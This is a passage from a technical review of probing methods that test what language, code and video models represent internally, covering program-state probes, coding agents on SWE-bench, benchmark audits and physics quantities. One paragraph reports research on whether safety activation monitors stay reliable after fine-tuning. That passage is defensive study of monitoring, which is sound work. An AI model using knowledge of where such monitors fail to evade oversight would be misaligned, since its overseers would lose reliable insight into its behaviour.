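The cheaper difference is a safe substitute if reading K′ from a model of K is at least as easy as reading K from a model of K′, that is, if A(K, K′) ≥ A(K′, K). In that case,

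A(K, K) − A(K′, K) ≥ A(K, K) − A(K, K′).

If the right-hand side is positive, so is the left-hand side, which means the model's training has contributed something. Jin and Rinard also require K′ to be no harder than K when the model and the probe both use it. Under this condition, the conclusion also holds when the two languages swap roles.

They met these conditions by exchanging only the three operations that move or turn the robot. `turnRight` became a left turn, `turnLeft` became a step forward, and `move` became a right turn. Each language then has one operation for stepping forward, one for each turn, and two that are irrelevant to a probe. They trained a similar model and tested it on random programs instead of programs it had generated. To remove the surface cue, they replaced the final grid in the prompt with a copy of the starting grid.

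The gap between the two languages remained positive. For states at depths where the model had seen final grids in training, the probes with one and two hidden layers scored about 48% and 51%, with gaps of about 12 and 15 points. At other depths, the probes scored higher, about 52% and 58%, but the gaps were only about 4 and 7 points, so the higher scores were weaker evidence about the model. When Jin and Rinard repeated the test with only left and right exchanged, the gap fluctuated around zero. They attribute this to the mirror-image problem, and point out that one valid alternative language with a positive gap is enough to establish a contribution, even if another language shows no gap.

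Together, the two papers support a modest version of the original claim. Training on Karel programs led the model to represent something about the robot's unseen states. The evidence for this is the gap of 4 to 15 points rather than the semantic content of 82.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Another control is to apply the same probe to an untrained network. This control supported the probe results on Othello-GPT, but *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a case where it counted against the probe.

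X trained fifteen two-layer transformers on sequences from a simple random process. The process has four hidden states, jumps between them with fixed probabilities, and outputs one of six symbols at each step. The transformer receives only the symbols. Anyone who knows the process's probabilities can calculate exactly how likely each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. The labels are these calculated likelihoods, the best available estimate of the state, and they are closer than the true state to what a belief decoder is supposed to output.

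The transformers learned to predict the next symbol almost as well as is mathematically possible. When the symbols gave strong clues about the state, a linear probe recovered the exact probabilities with an R² of 0.925. But the same probe did nearly as well on an untrained transformer. Its average KL divergence from the exact probabilities (zero for a perfect match) was 0.0319 before training and 0.0291 after. With weaker clues, the error was 0.0247 before training and 0.0246 after, while a probe that received only the last four symbols had an error of 0.0114. An untrained transformer still passes on recent symbols in scrambled form, and in this task the last few symbols are enough to estimate the state well.

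The intervention gave clearer evidence. X replaced the model's activation at one position with the average activation for a chosen state, then measured the mismatch between the model's output and the exact symbol probabilities for that state. In the setting with strong clues, the mismatch was 0.785 without the replacement, 0.323 with the average for the right state, and 0.938 with the average for a wrong state. These representations therefore affected the model's predictions, although the probe's score could not show that training had created them.

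### An accurate model and a failed probe

All the problems so far concern probes that succeed too easily. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, report a probe that failed on a model that plainly works. Their programs assign digits or other variables to variables, and the last line asks for a value. A short version is:

```
1  b = 8
2  q = b
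3  d = 2
4  z = q
5  #z:
```

Finding the answer, 8, takes three steps, from `z` to `q` to `b` to 8. The real programs had sixteen assignments, some of them distractors, and up to four steps between the question and the answer. A transformer with 37.8 million parameters, trained from scratch on 450,000 such programs, answered over 99.9% of new programs correctly.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model updates a full table of variables line by line, as an interpreter does. They fitted linear probes to the hidden state at the end of each line to predict the value of all 26 letters, each of which could be a digit or unassigned. The best layer gave the right value for 30.87% of assigned variables and the complete table for 8.90% of lines. Even the second figure may overstate how well the probe works, because only one variable has a value after the first line, and a probe that was right after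 that line and no other would score 6.25%.

They then traced the information by patching, which means copying part of the model's internal state from one run into another. In the example, they would run a second program with `b = 3` in place of `b = 8`, copy the hidden state at one token and layer into the run of the original program, and see whether the answer changed to 3. If it did, that hidden state carried the value that the model used. The patches that worked followed the chain of assignments, with the value passing from the digit to the `b` in line 2, then to the `q` in line 4, then to the question, in deeper layers at each step. The main exceptions were programs with the answer in line 1, where the model often used a shortcut from early in training, copying the first line's digit straight to the end.

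The researchers also looked for the parts of the hidden state that encode digits and variable names. They used linear classifiers at the token to the right of each equals sign to select 10 components for digits and 26 for names. Swapping only those components between programs had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases for digits and 87.08% for names. Linear methods located the information once the researchers applied them at the right token and tested for the contents of one line instead of the whole table.

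Wu and colleagues suggest that the model tracks only the assignments it needs, but this can't be the whole explanation. The question comes in the last line, and a transformer of this kind computes the hidden state at each token only from that token and earlier ones. The hidden states at line 2 therefore can't depend on whether the question is about `q`. The model can favour variables that are likely to matter, since the researchers' generator preferred long chains, but it can't discard everything irrelevant to a later question. More likely, each line's information stays at that line's own tokens, and later layers retrieve the relevant information when the question arrives. The full table could then be recoverable from all the tokens together, even if no single token contains all of it.

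A failed probe therefore shows only that this type of probe, with this much training data, did not find this quantity at these tokens and layers. The quantity may be somewhere else or spread over several places. It may also have a form that a linear probe cannot read, or the researchers' labels may not match the way the model represents it, as happened with black and white discs in Othello.

### Tracking state without simulating each step

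The model may also reach the right state without going through most of the intermediate ones. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this with shuffles of three or five objects. Each step rearranges the objects, and the model has to output their order after every step. The task is simple but fairly general, because many other problems, including evaluating logical expressions, can be rewritten as shuffles of five objects.

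A program that simulated the shuffles would start with the original order and apply one step at a time. If a transformer did this with one step per layer, a sequence of 100 steps would need about 100 layers. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of it in the models they examined, which were mostly versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model that they trained further on this task. They also trained some models from scratch. The probing and patching results fitted a method that combines neighbouring steps in groups. With eight shuffles a₁ to a₈, it works like this at the last position:

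- After one layer, the hidden state contains the combined effect of a₇a₈.
- After two layers, it contains the combined effect of a₅a₆a₇a₈.
- After three layers, it contains the effect of all eight, which gives the final order.

The number of steps covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. This works because combining shuffles is associative, so (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄) has the same effect as applying the four in sequence.

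With this method, the hidden state at the eighth position after two layers describes how the last four shuffles rearrange whatever order they are given. It does not contain the order of the objects at any moment, so a probe for the program state would fail there, even though the model has made substantial progress toward the correct answer. Consistent with this, the probes' accuracy on the state rose roughly exponentially with depth.

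Some models used a variant of this method that starts with parity, which is whether the shuffles so far amount to an even or an odd number of swaps. They computed parity in early layers, where a linear probe could read it, and used the grouping method to work out the rest. In the other models, a linear probe could recover parity only at the last layer or not at all. Those models still gave the right order of the objects, which determines the parity. A person could read the order from a probe in the last layers and easily calculate the parity, even where a probe for parity itself had failed.

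Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which of the two methods a model used. GPT-2 models split about evenly between them, while Pythia models tended to use parity only if they had not been pretrained on ordinary text. Models that used the plain grouping method usually handled longer sequences better. A map of where one small model keeps its state may therefore be wrong for another model with the same architecture and training examples.

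A network trained only on final answers may not compute the expected intermediate state. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) describes three four-layer transformers, each with about 540,000 parameters, that answered every test question correctly after training on the answers alone. In the one model tested with linear probes, the probes identified an intermediate state with sixteen possible values only 23.80% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. When two intermediate states led to the same answer, the probes could hardly distinguish them (50.39% accuracy). Training on answers alone does not obviously require a model to keep such states separate. But the probes had missed the 70% target set in advance, so the researchers stopped there and did no patching. Their result doesn't show whether the model merged the states or kept them in a form that the probes missed.

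In other cases, a transformer may fail to track the state. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, the models received the correct order after every step during training. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) uses shuffles of five objects written as interactive Python sessions, which revealed the state after every one, two, four or eight commands. A transformer with 280 million parameters did not learn to track the state from these sessions. A linear recurrent network of the same size, which reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, learned to track it perfectly and continued to work on longer sessions. Only one of the recurrent network's heads (parallel units within a layer) affected its predictions of the state when rescaled on its own. Before probing a model for program state, it therefore helps to check that the model can answer questions about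 that state. If it can't, a high probe score is more likely to reflect what the probe itself has computed from the text.

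## Reading program state in large code models and coding agents

Researchers who probe a large pretrained model have much less control than Jin and Rinard had with Karel. They rarely know everything in the model's training data, and ordinary code contains many surface cues, such as numbers, names and error messages, that may reveal the answer.

### Guessing among the values in view

Consider a model that has to complete the last line of this program:

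```
1  a = 4
2  b = 7
3  c = a
4  a = 9
5  # c is
```

The answer is 4. Guessing a digit at random would be right one time in ten, but a probe that detects which digits appear in the text (4, 7 and 9) and picks one of them at random is right one time in three. With K different values in the text, this present-value baseline is 1/K. A probe that does no better than 1/K gives no evidence that the model connected the right value to `c`.

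The choice of baseline can change the conclusion drawn from a probe's accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses prompts that pair K entities with one task each, add distracting text, and then ask for one entity's task. The tasks come from a pool of 25. With K = 6, guessing from the whole pool is right 4% of the time, and guessing among the six tasks in the prompt is right 16.7% of the time. A probe with 17% accuracy would therefore score about four times pool chance, but only about as well as a random guess among the six tasks in the prompt.

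### When the model gives the wrong answer

As in the arithmetic experiment, the model's errors are the most informative cases. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) defines legible failures as errors where a linear probe can still recover the right pairing from the hidden state. Across the models tested, the probe's accuracy on errors exceeded 1/K by 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30).

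A model's output scores can carry information that its answer leaves out, as they did when Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time. Suppose there are two candidates, 0 and 1. The score for 0 is always 0, while the score for 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model always answers 0 because 0 has the higher score, but anyone can tell the right answer from the score for 1. A probe on the hidden state would be correct on every error without finding anything that the output scores lacked, so its success would not be enough to conclude that the model knew the answer and failed to give it.

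Ravulapalli and Chadha put this more generally. Let Z be the right answer, R the final hidden state, S the output scores, and Ẑ the candidate with the highest score. If H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for an ideal decoder of R, and so on for the others, then

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ),

because the model computes S from R, and Ẑ from S. Comparing a probe with the model's answer compares the two ends of this chain. To show that the hidden state contains something the scores have lost, researchers need to compare the probe with a decoder fitted to the scores.

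They made this comparison on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. On 193 wrong answers from the last snapshot, a decoder of the final hidden state was right 14.0% of the time and a decoder of the scores 18.1%. The test found no advantage for the hidden state, but it was a weak test because both decoders scored close to 1/K. The decoders had only about 20 training examples per candidate, and the wording of the prompts changed between training and testing. In a separate experiment on the same model, a probe recovered the right pairing on 95.3% of errors. The experiments differed in several ways, so no single cause explains the gap, but the gap is a reason not to quote the higher figure alone.

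### Values that a program computes

A model could copy the pairings directly from these prompts. When Ravulapalli and Chadha tested program state by asking for values that result from following a program, most of the evidence became weaker.

The best result came from small Python programs in which the model had to track a variable. When six models made errors, probes recovered the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the 1/K baseline and clearly favoured it over the most recently mentioned value. But the probes never did better than the model's own output scores. The value they recovered was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe the right value as absent from the text. If so, guessing among the values shown there would always be wrong, and 1/K is only a conventional baseline.

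They also ran published solutions to two sets of programming exercises, MBPP and HumanEval, and recorded the final value of a variable. For three of four code models, the probe scored 2.8 to 3.7 times the chance rate for ten possible values, above their preregistered target. But only about three values were in view, so a random guess among them would be right 31% of the time. Against that baseline, the probes for all four models scored 0.9 to 1.2 times chance.

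In the Boxes task, a text describes what each box contains and then how the contents are moved. If a book starts in box 1 and is later moved to box 3, a probe for the current state should locate it in box 3. The probes recovered the original contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87 but the updated contents with an accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.29, so they were mostly reading the initial state given in the prompt.

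The last test used CRUXEval, a set of short Python functions whose output the model has to predict. The four models made only 7 to 12 errors each, while the plan required at least 40, so the failure to find a gap between the probe and the models' answers is only weak evidence for or against one. At the position where the model gives its answer, the function's input could be decoded at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance and its output at 2.7 to 5.1 times. We would expect this pattern from a probe that relies on surface cues, because the input is in the prompt and the output usually has to be computed.

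Outsiders can't yet check all of this. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that the revised code and corrected figures are not in the public repository, that the program behind one set of results is missing, and that some background statistics come from a transcribed internal summary. The exact multiples are therefore provisional, but the difference between the two baselines does not depend on them.

### A more accurate reading than the model's belief

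When a model answers wrongly, its stated answer differs from the truth, but the error does not show what the model's estimate was. Suppose the right value is 4, the model answers 9 and the probe outputs 4. The model may have settled on 4 and lost it in later layers. It may have been divided, with 9 slightly ahead of 4. Or it may have kept only the assignments, and the probe learned to work out the answer from them. The second-choice results fit a divided model in a good share of cases. An accurate report of that model's belief would be something like "9 with 50% and 4 with 35%". A probe trained on the true values outputs 4, which is correct but describes the model's belief less accurately.

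Correcting a model's output by changing its hidden state is also weak evidence that the model already had the right answer. In the pairing task, Ravulapalli and Chadha added a vector pointing from the model's wrong answer towards the probe's answer. At the end of Pythia-1.4B's training, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random vector of the same length corrected 21. They also tried steering towards the true answer, taken from the answer key. Early in training, at step 8,000, this corrected 239 of 298 errors, while steering towards the probe's answer corrected 56. Inserting the right answer can evidently correct the output even when the probe rarely finds that answer in the model.

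On real code, even steering towards a wrong value repaired some errors in every model. In the clearest case, the repair rate was 0.33 for a wrong value and 0.49 for the probe's value. Perhaps any push away from the model's first choice sometimes leads it to a correct second choice.

### Availability and readiness

Steering adds information from outside, but the test in *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) moves an unchanged hidden state into a prompt without the program. If the remaining layers still produce the right answer, the hidden state must have carried it in a form they can use. The paper calls an answer "available" when a linear probe can recover it and "ready" when the model's later layers can.

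They generated 24,300 short Python programs in six families, such as arithmetic, nested function calls and loops. Every answer is a single digit. This is a simplified example:

```
x = 2
y = 6
x, y = y, x + 1
x, y = y, x + 1
x, y = y, x + 1
# The value of x is "
```

The pair (x, y) goes from (2, 6) to (6, 3), (3, 7) and (7, 4), so the answer is 7. The answer does not appear in the text, unlike in the first example of this section.

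For each layer ℓ, Chen and colleagues took the hidden state h at the end of the prompt and made two predictions from it:

- **Linear probing:** softmax(W·h + b), with weights W and offsets b fitted separately for that layer. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities.
- **Context-stripped decoding:** softmax(z_patch − z_base). They ran the model on the last line alone, without the program, replaced the hidden state at the end of that line with h after layer ℓ, and let the remaining layers continue. This gives the scores z_patch. The scores z_base come from the same line without the replacement.

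The subtraction matters because the last line alone makes some digits more likely than others, especially 1. The most likely digit was typically about fifteen times as probable as the least likely.

Let t be the right digit, p(ℓ) the probe's top choice at layer ℓ, and c(ℓ) the top choice from context-stripped decoding. The two landmarks are

availability = min{ℓ : p(ℓ) = t}

readiness = min{ℓ : p(ℓ) = t and c(ℓ) = t}.

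If the probe is first correct at layer 5 and both methods are first correct at layer 16, the gap is 11 layers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the main model, the average gap was 10.7 of 28 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across all 16 models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of model depth.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Readiness requires the probe to be right as well, so it can never come before availability. Availability requires the probe to be right at only one layer, so a lucky guess can make it appear too early. If a probe had an independent 20% chance of being right at each of the first four layers, it would be right at least once for 59% of programs. Chen and colleagues report average probe accuracies between 0.20 and 0.72 over the first 15% of layers, depending on the model and task. Their main findings held when they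 required two or three correct layers in a row. That helps, but a lucky guess can easily last for several layers because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states.

Surface cues probably contribute too. Across the models, the answer became available earliest, after about 10% of the layers, in programs that only pass a value along unchanged, where the program text contains the answer. In programs with loops, it became available after 12%, which is surprisingly early for a computation with several dependent steps. The generator used small starting values and produced some digits more often than others, so a probe could learn which answers are likely before the model has finished the computation.

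Readiness is harder to attribute to a probe's guesses, because the model's own layers must produce the answer. Chen and colleagues also checked whether moving the hidden state had itself created the result. They left the state in the original prompt and blocked later layers from retrieving anything more from the program. Accuracy followed almost the same curve across layers, with a correlation of 0.978. However, both tests cover only the end of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found, using chains of assignments, that a model can keep information at earlier tokens and retrieve it later. The model may therefore still be able to retrieve an answer that is not ready at the last token.

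The method also shows that a model's estimate can change from layer to layer. The main model reached readiness but still answered wrongly on 25.4% of programs with two arithmetic steps and 47.5% of those with four. For such cases across all six families, Chen and colleagues blended the hidden state from the readiness layer back in at a later layer. At the nearest layer they tried, this restored the right answer in 47.8% of cases on average. A probe at the earlier layer might have output the right digit and a probe near the end the wrong one. Both could be accurate readings, so a decoded estimate has to be reported with the layer it came from.

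### Misleading names and random labels

Researchers can measure how much a surface cue contributes by making it point to the wrong answer. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) did this for types, the categories (such as whole number, text or list) that determine what a program can do with a value. A type can be worked out without running the program. They generated 90,000 programs each in Java, Python with type labels and Python without them. They then renamed the variables after wrong types, so a variable containing a whole number might be called `var_str`, where "str" stands for text.

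In unlabelled Python, probes for the type of a function's input were 84 points more accurate than the control for CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 85 points more accurate for the smaller SantaCoder. With misleading names, these margins fell to 61 and 76 points. Names therefore contributed to the original scores but did not account for most of them. However, the values in the code can still reveal types, as in `n = 30328`, where `n` is clearly a whole number whatever its name.

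A harder question was what type a function call would return, which requires the model to find the function that accepts the given input and then determine what it produces. On this question, the margins in unlabelled Python were only 44 and 40 points, and both fell to 32 when the names were misleading. Probes for identifying which of two functions fitted the call did only 12 and 4 points better than the control.

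The control, a probe trained on random labels, scored close to chance throughout. It would not have revealed a problem with the names, because random labels have no connection to them.

### Coding agents

A much larger experiment on coding agents has the same weakness. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it submits a solution. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) recorded 22,714 runs by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The 1,231 tasks came from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each task requires a change to a real software project, and tests check the result. The median run had 52 steps and two edits.

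After every edit, Silva and colleagues evaluated the program for four properties, and the resulting labels applied until the next edit. They then fitted linear probes to the agents' hidden states. Their score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random case with the property above a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the scores at the best layer:

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
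|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| It passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| A test that passed at the start now fails | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Probes also transferred between the benchmarks. A probe trained on one benchmark to predict whether the program passes the tests reached an AUC between 0.65 and 0.78 on the other. Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the program's properties several steps ahead. For Laguna, the AUC for passing the tests fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 on Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on Pro, as the probes predicted up to 25 steps ahead. They interpret these results as a "latent programming horizon", meaning that the hidden states represent code the agent has not yet written.

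These scores show that the hidden states contain information about the outcome, but that information may not come from a representation of the program. Agents run tests as they work, and the results enter the prompt. If the agent has just read that three tests failed, a probe can use that message to predict that the program will also fail the benchmark's tests. Each label covers everything between two edits, so the data can include many tokens that follow such messages.

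Task difficulty could also explain much of the result. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 programming problems and recorded its hidden state at the end of each prompt, before it had written any code. A linear probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave only 0.657, and the probe still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states. Since the probe had no program state to read, it presumably detected whether the problem was of a kind that the model could solve. Silva and colleagues kept all runs of a task in the same part of the data, so their probes could not memorise which tasks were easy, but they could still learn features that easy tasks have in common.

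The labels give probes another cue. Before the first edit, three of the four properties are false by construction: the benchmark's tests don't yet pass, the number of failures has not fallen, and no test has stopped passing. A probe can therefore raise its score a lot by detecting whether the agent has edited anything. In a hypothetical dataset where 40% of the hidden states come from before the first edit and half of the later ones come from programs that pass, a probe that detected only whether an edit had occurred would reach an AUC of 0.79 for predicting whether the tests pass.

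Probes for the first property, whether the program compiles, have a different problem. On SWE-bench Pro, they scored 0.76 and 0.73 at the first layer, nearly as high as at the best layer, but they scored 0.56 or less when moved to the other benchmark. SWE-bench Pro contains several programming languages, so these probes may have learned in which languages code more often fails to compile.

Silva and colleagues' control does not show which cue their probes used. They retrained each probe on shuffled labels, and the AUC fell to about 0.50. But shuffling breaks the labels' connection to everything else, including error messages, task difficulty and the agent's progress, so a probe trained on shuffled labels has to score about 0.50 on new tasks, whichever cue the original probe used.

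The look-ahead results also need to be compared with a baseline that predicts no change, as Jin and Rinard did for their look-ahead probes. Because 38% of the runs had fewer than two edits, the program 25 steps ahead was often the same as the current one. Task difficulty could explain why the AUC levelled off at about 0.60 on Pro, even 50 steps ahead. A hard task stays hard throughout a run, while a plan for particular edits should become less informative the further ahead the prediction is.

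The data would allow stricter tests. Silva and colleagues ran each agent up to ten times on the same task, so they could compare passing and failing edits within a task, which would remove most of the effect of difficulty. They could also use only the hidden states after an edit and before the next command output. If a probe still separated passing edits from failing ones, that would be much stronger evidence that the agent represents the program. As they acknowledge, they would still need an intervention to show that the agent uses this representation.

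### Passing the tests and being correct

Silva and colleagues call passing the benchmark's tests "full correctness". As with the backup script, the test result is exact but is only a proxy for whether the code works, and recent audits show that it can be a poor one.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the full set of 500. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. The rate of faults among the remaining 362 problems may be very different, since OpenAI chose the 138 because o3 often failed them. The research group Epoch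 AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. The labels for the agent probes came from these two benchmarks.

Such faults can bias the labels as well as add random noise. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, nearly every attempt fails, even if the code works. The label then depends almost entirely on the task. A probe can raise its score by recognising that kind of task, while a probe that detected working code would score lower. Tests can also pass a faulty program because they never trigger its fault. A high AUC on these labels is therefore evidence that a probe predicts test results. To test whether it predicts correctness, researchers would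 need a sample of programs that engineers had checked independently, including some on which the engineers and the tests disagree.

### Probes after further training

Developers often keep training a model after a probe has been fitted to it. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed this process in an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters, whose developers rewarded it for writing working code. The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training fell from 86.4% to 71.4% when they applied it unchanged to later versions. When they refitted the probe for each version, accuracy fell only to 79.2%, so refitting recovered about half of the loss.

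Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested the problem more widely, on probes that developers might use to monitor a model for safety. Quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely, mostly left the probes intact. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) often made them unreliable. Probes for private personal information degraded most, while probes for whether a model would refuse a request were fairly stable. Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning and proposes a label-free method for realigning them with the new model.

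A probe that reads the value of a program variable is easy to retest, because an interpreter can produce new labels within minutes. If a probe for an open-world question deteriorated in the same way, nobody would have the labels needed to detect it.

### Models trained on execution traces

Most code models learn mainly from program text, but some also learn from traces, which are records of what programs do. One is Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta's research group FAIR. Its training data included traces from more than 120 million Python functions, according to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026). Each trace alternates between a line of code and the values of all variables after that line, and the model learns to predict both (*Debugging code world models*, 2026). For a function that sets v to x + 1 and returns v, a call with x = 3 would give a state with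 x = 3, then one with v = 4, and finally the returned value 4.

When a model writes out the program state line by line, an interpreter can check the stated values and find the first line where the model goes wrong, without a probe. But the printed states also create a strong surface cue. Once the model has written v = 4, a probe on any later token can recover the 4 from the text.

A useful experiment would therefore fit the probe to hidden states from before the model prints any program states. Researchers could ask directly for a program's final value, using programs whose intermediate values never appear in the text. They would also need to run the probe on a version of the model from before it was trained on traces, and to train a decoder on the output scores for comparison. If the probe recovered the intermediate values only from the trace-trained model, and did so better than the output-score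 decoder, that would be good evidence that learning to write out program states had also taught the model to compute them internally.

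## Reading physical quantities and testing whether the model uses them

When a probe recovers the value of a program variable, that value often appears somewhere in the prompt. Physical quantities, such as the mass of a block in a video, need not appear in the input. There is also a natural way to test whether a model uses them. If it relies on the block's mass, its forecast of the block's motion should change when the mass does.

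### Labels from a physics engine

A physics engine is a simulator that computes how objects move and collide. A researcher sets each object's mass, friction, starting position and starting velocity, and the engine then advances the scene in short time steps. The researcher can use the mass and friction as labels, along with the position and velocity that the engine stores at every step and the kinetic energy given by a formula such as ½mv².

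Probes for such quantities are regressions, and researchers usually score them with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ is the probe's output and ȳ is the mean of the true values. Suppose three blocks have masses of 1, 2 and 3 kg and the probe outputs 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 2, so R² is 0.75. A probe that always outputs the mean scores 0, and a probe with larger errors than that scores below 0.

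A high R² is weak evidence when the quantity is already in the input. An image of a ball shows the ball's position, so a probe can find that position in any network that preserves the layout of the image. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, gave a network the reading of a robot's force sensor as part of its input and fitted a probe to recover the same reading from the hidden state. The R² was 0.91 before the network was trained and 0.88 afterward.

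Mass is a better test because two blocks can look the same and have different masses. Estimating a block's mass requires comparing the push on it with the change in its speed, so the probe can't simply copy the answer from the input. The model may make that comparison, but the probe could also make it if the hidden state contains the raw measurements, so the probe still needs a baseline. Velocity is an intermediate case, since estimating it takes two successive images.

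### A language model forecasting masses on springs

Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, looked for energy in the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model. They simulated three masses in a line with springs between neighbours, using random masses, spring constants and natural lengths. They prompted the model to act as a physics simulator and gave it the three positions at 32 to 512 past time steps, but no masses, velocities or energies. The model then forecast the third mass's position for 32 more steps, and was given the true positions of the other two at each step. Its forecasts improved with longer histories.

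Just before each forecast, Song and colleagues recorded the hidden state, which has 5,120 numbers, at 11 layers. They calculated how strongly each number correlated with each physical quantity, rather than fitting a probe to the whole hidden state, and plotted the 30 strongest correlations. They report the strengths only as graphs. The correlations with kinetic energy, potential energy and the difference between them (the Lagrangian) were weak in the early layers and strongest in the middle ones. They rose with the length of the history and were higher when the model forecast well than when it failed. The peak correlation with the Lagrangian also rose with model size, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Two other model families, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, had different patterns across layers.

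The result for total energy needs care because each correlation used only 20 different energies. Without friction, a system's total energy never changes, so all 32 forecast steps of a trajectory have the same label, and each correlation used 20 trajectories. If the 5,120 numbers were unrelated to energy and to one another, and barely changed within a trajectory, the largest of their correlations with 20 energies would still typically be about 0.7. Song and colleagues also tested random values of similar size in place of energy and found no substantial correlation. But if they drew a new random value at every step, this baseline had 640 different values to match and was too easy to beat. A fair comparison would use one random value per trajectory.

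Kinetic and potential energy change from step to step, so they avoid this problem, but they correlate with a surface cue. When the masses move fast, the printed positions change quickly, so any number in the hidden state that tracks the size of those changes will correlate with kinetic energy. To see whether the model adds anything, researchers could fit a probe directly to the positions in the prompt and the differences between them.

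Song and colleagues also tested whether the numbers that correlate with energy matter to the forecast. They computed an attribution for each number in the hidden state by multiplying its value by the rate at which the log-probability of the forecast digits changes with it. For good forecasts, middle-layer numbers that correlated more strongly with energy tended to have larger attributions. For failed forecasts there was little or no such relationship, and the same was generally true for the position and velocity of the third mass.

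This evidence is suggestive, but the attributions only estimate what a tiny change would do. Nobody intervened on the hidden state to see whether the forecast responded as it should to a change in energy. Song and colleagues explain that it is unclear how to build a direction that steers a model along a continuous physical quantity. The failed cases are also a limited comparison, because in most of them the model's output had collapsed to a nearly constant position.

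### The positions of objects in a video generator

Jain and Wu (2026), in *RIGIDBENCH*, did intervene, on the open video generator Wan 2.2. They used the physics engine Bullet to simulate 5,000 short scenes of objects falling, bouncing, rolling and colliding, and rendered them as video. Because Wan generates video by removing noise step by step, they added noise to the clips at five levels, fed them to the model and recorded its hidden states after each of 30 layers. For each object, they averaged the hidden states at the tokens that covered it during a stretch of up to four frames.

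They fitted linear and nonlinear probes to these averages and did the same with an untrained copy of the network. They also probed a version of Wan that they had trained further on the same 5,000 clips. The scores are averages over all layers and noise levels. Contact is whether the object is touching something, and its score is the AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

| Network | Position, linear (R²) | Position, nonlinear (R²) | Contact, linear (AUC) | Contact, nonlinear (AUC) |
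|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Wan 2.2, trained further | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to 0 for position and 0.5 for contact, but as with the coding agents, this control could not have revealed a surface cue. Probing an untrained network did reveal one. A nonlinear probe recovered most of the variation in position without any learned features, because the noisy clip still contains the object. A linear probe's score rose from 0.39 on the untrained network to 0.71 on the trained one, which is the evidence that training organised this information.

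Position was the only continuous quantity that the probes recovered well. For Wan 2.2, the average R² for an object's orientation was 0.02 with a linear probe and 0.04 with a nonlinear one. For velocity, the average was −14.96 with a linear probe and −0.01 with a nonlinear one, and the best nonlinear probe at any layer and noise level reached 0.28. A score of −15 is far worse than always guessing the mean, so the linear probe's fit did not generalize to new clips, and its failure is weak evidence about what Wan represents. Each probe also received the hidden state for only one short stretch of video, but information about motion may be in the differences between stretches.

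To test whether Wan uses position, Jain and Wu deleted the position information. At a given layer, they fitted a linear regression for position, removed the directions it used, and fitted another to what remained, repeating this until the R² fell below 0.05 or they had done it 30 times. This identified about 34 of the 3,072 dimensions on average, which they then removed from every token at that layer. Wan's loss on removing noise rose by 0.602, compared with 0.012 when they removed the same number of random dimensions and 0.023 when they removed the same amount of variation along the hidden states' main directions. Removing the position directions raised the loss most in all 100 clips tested.

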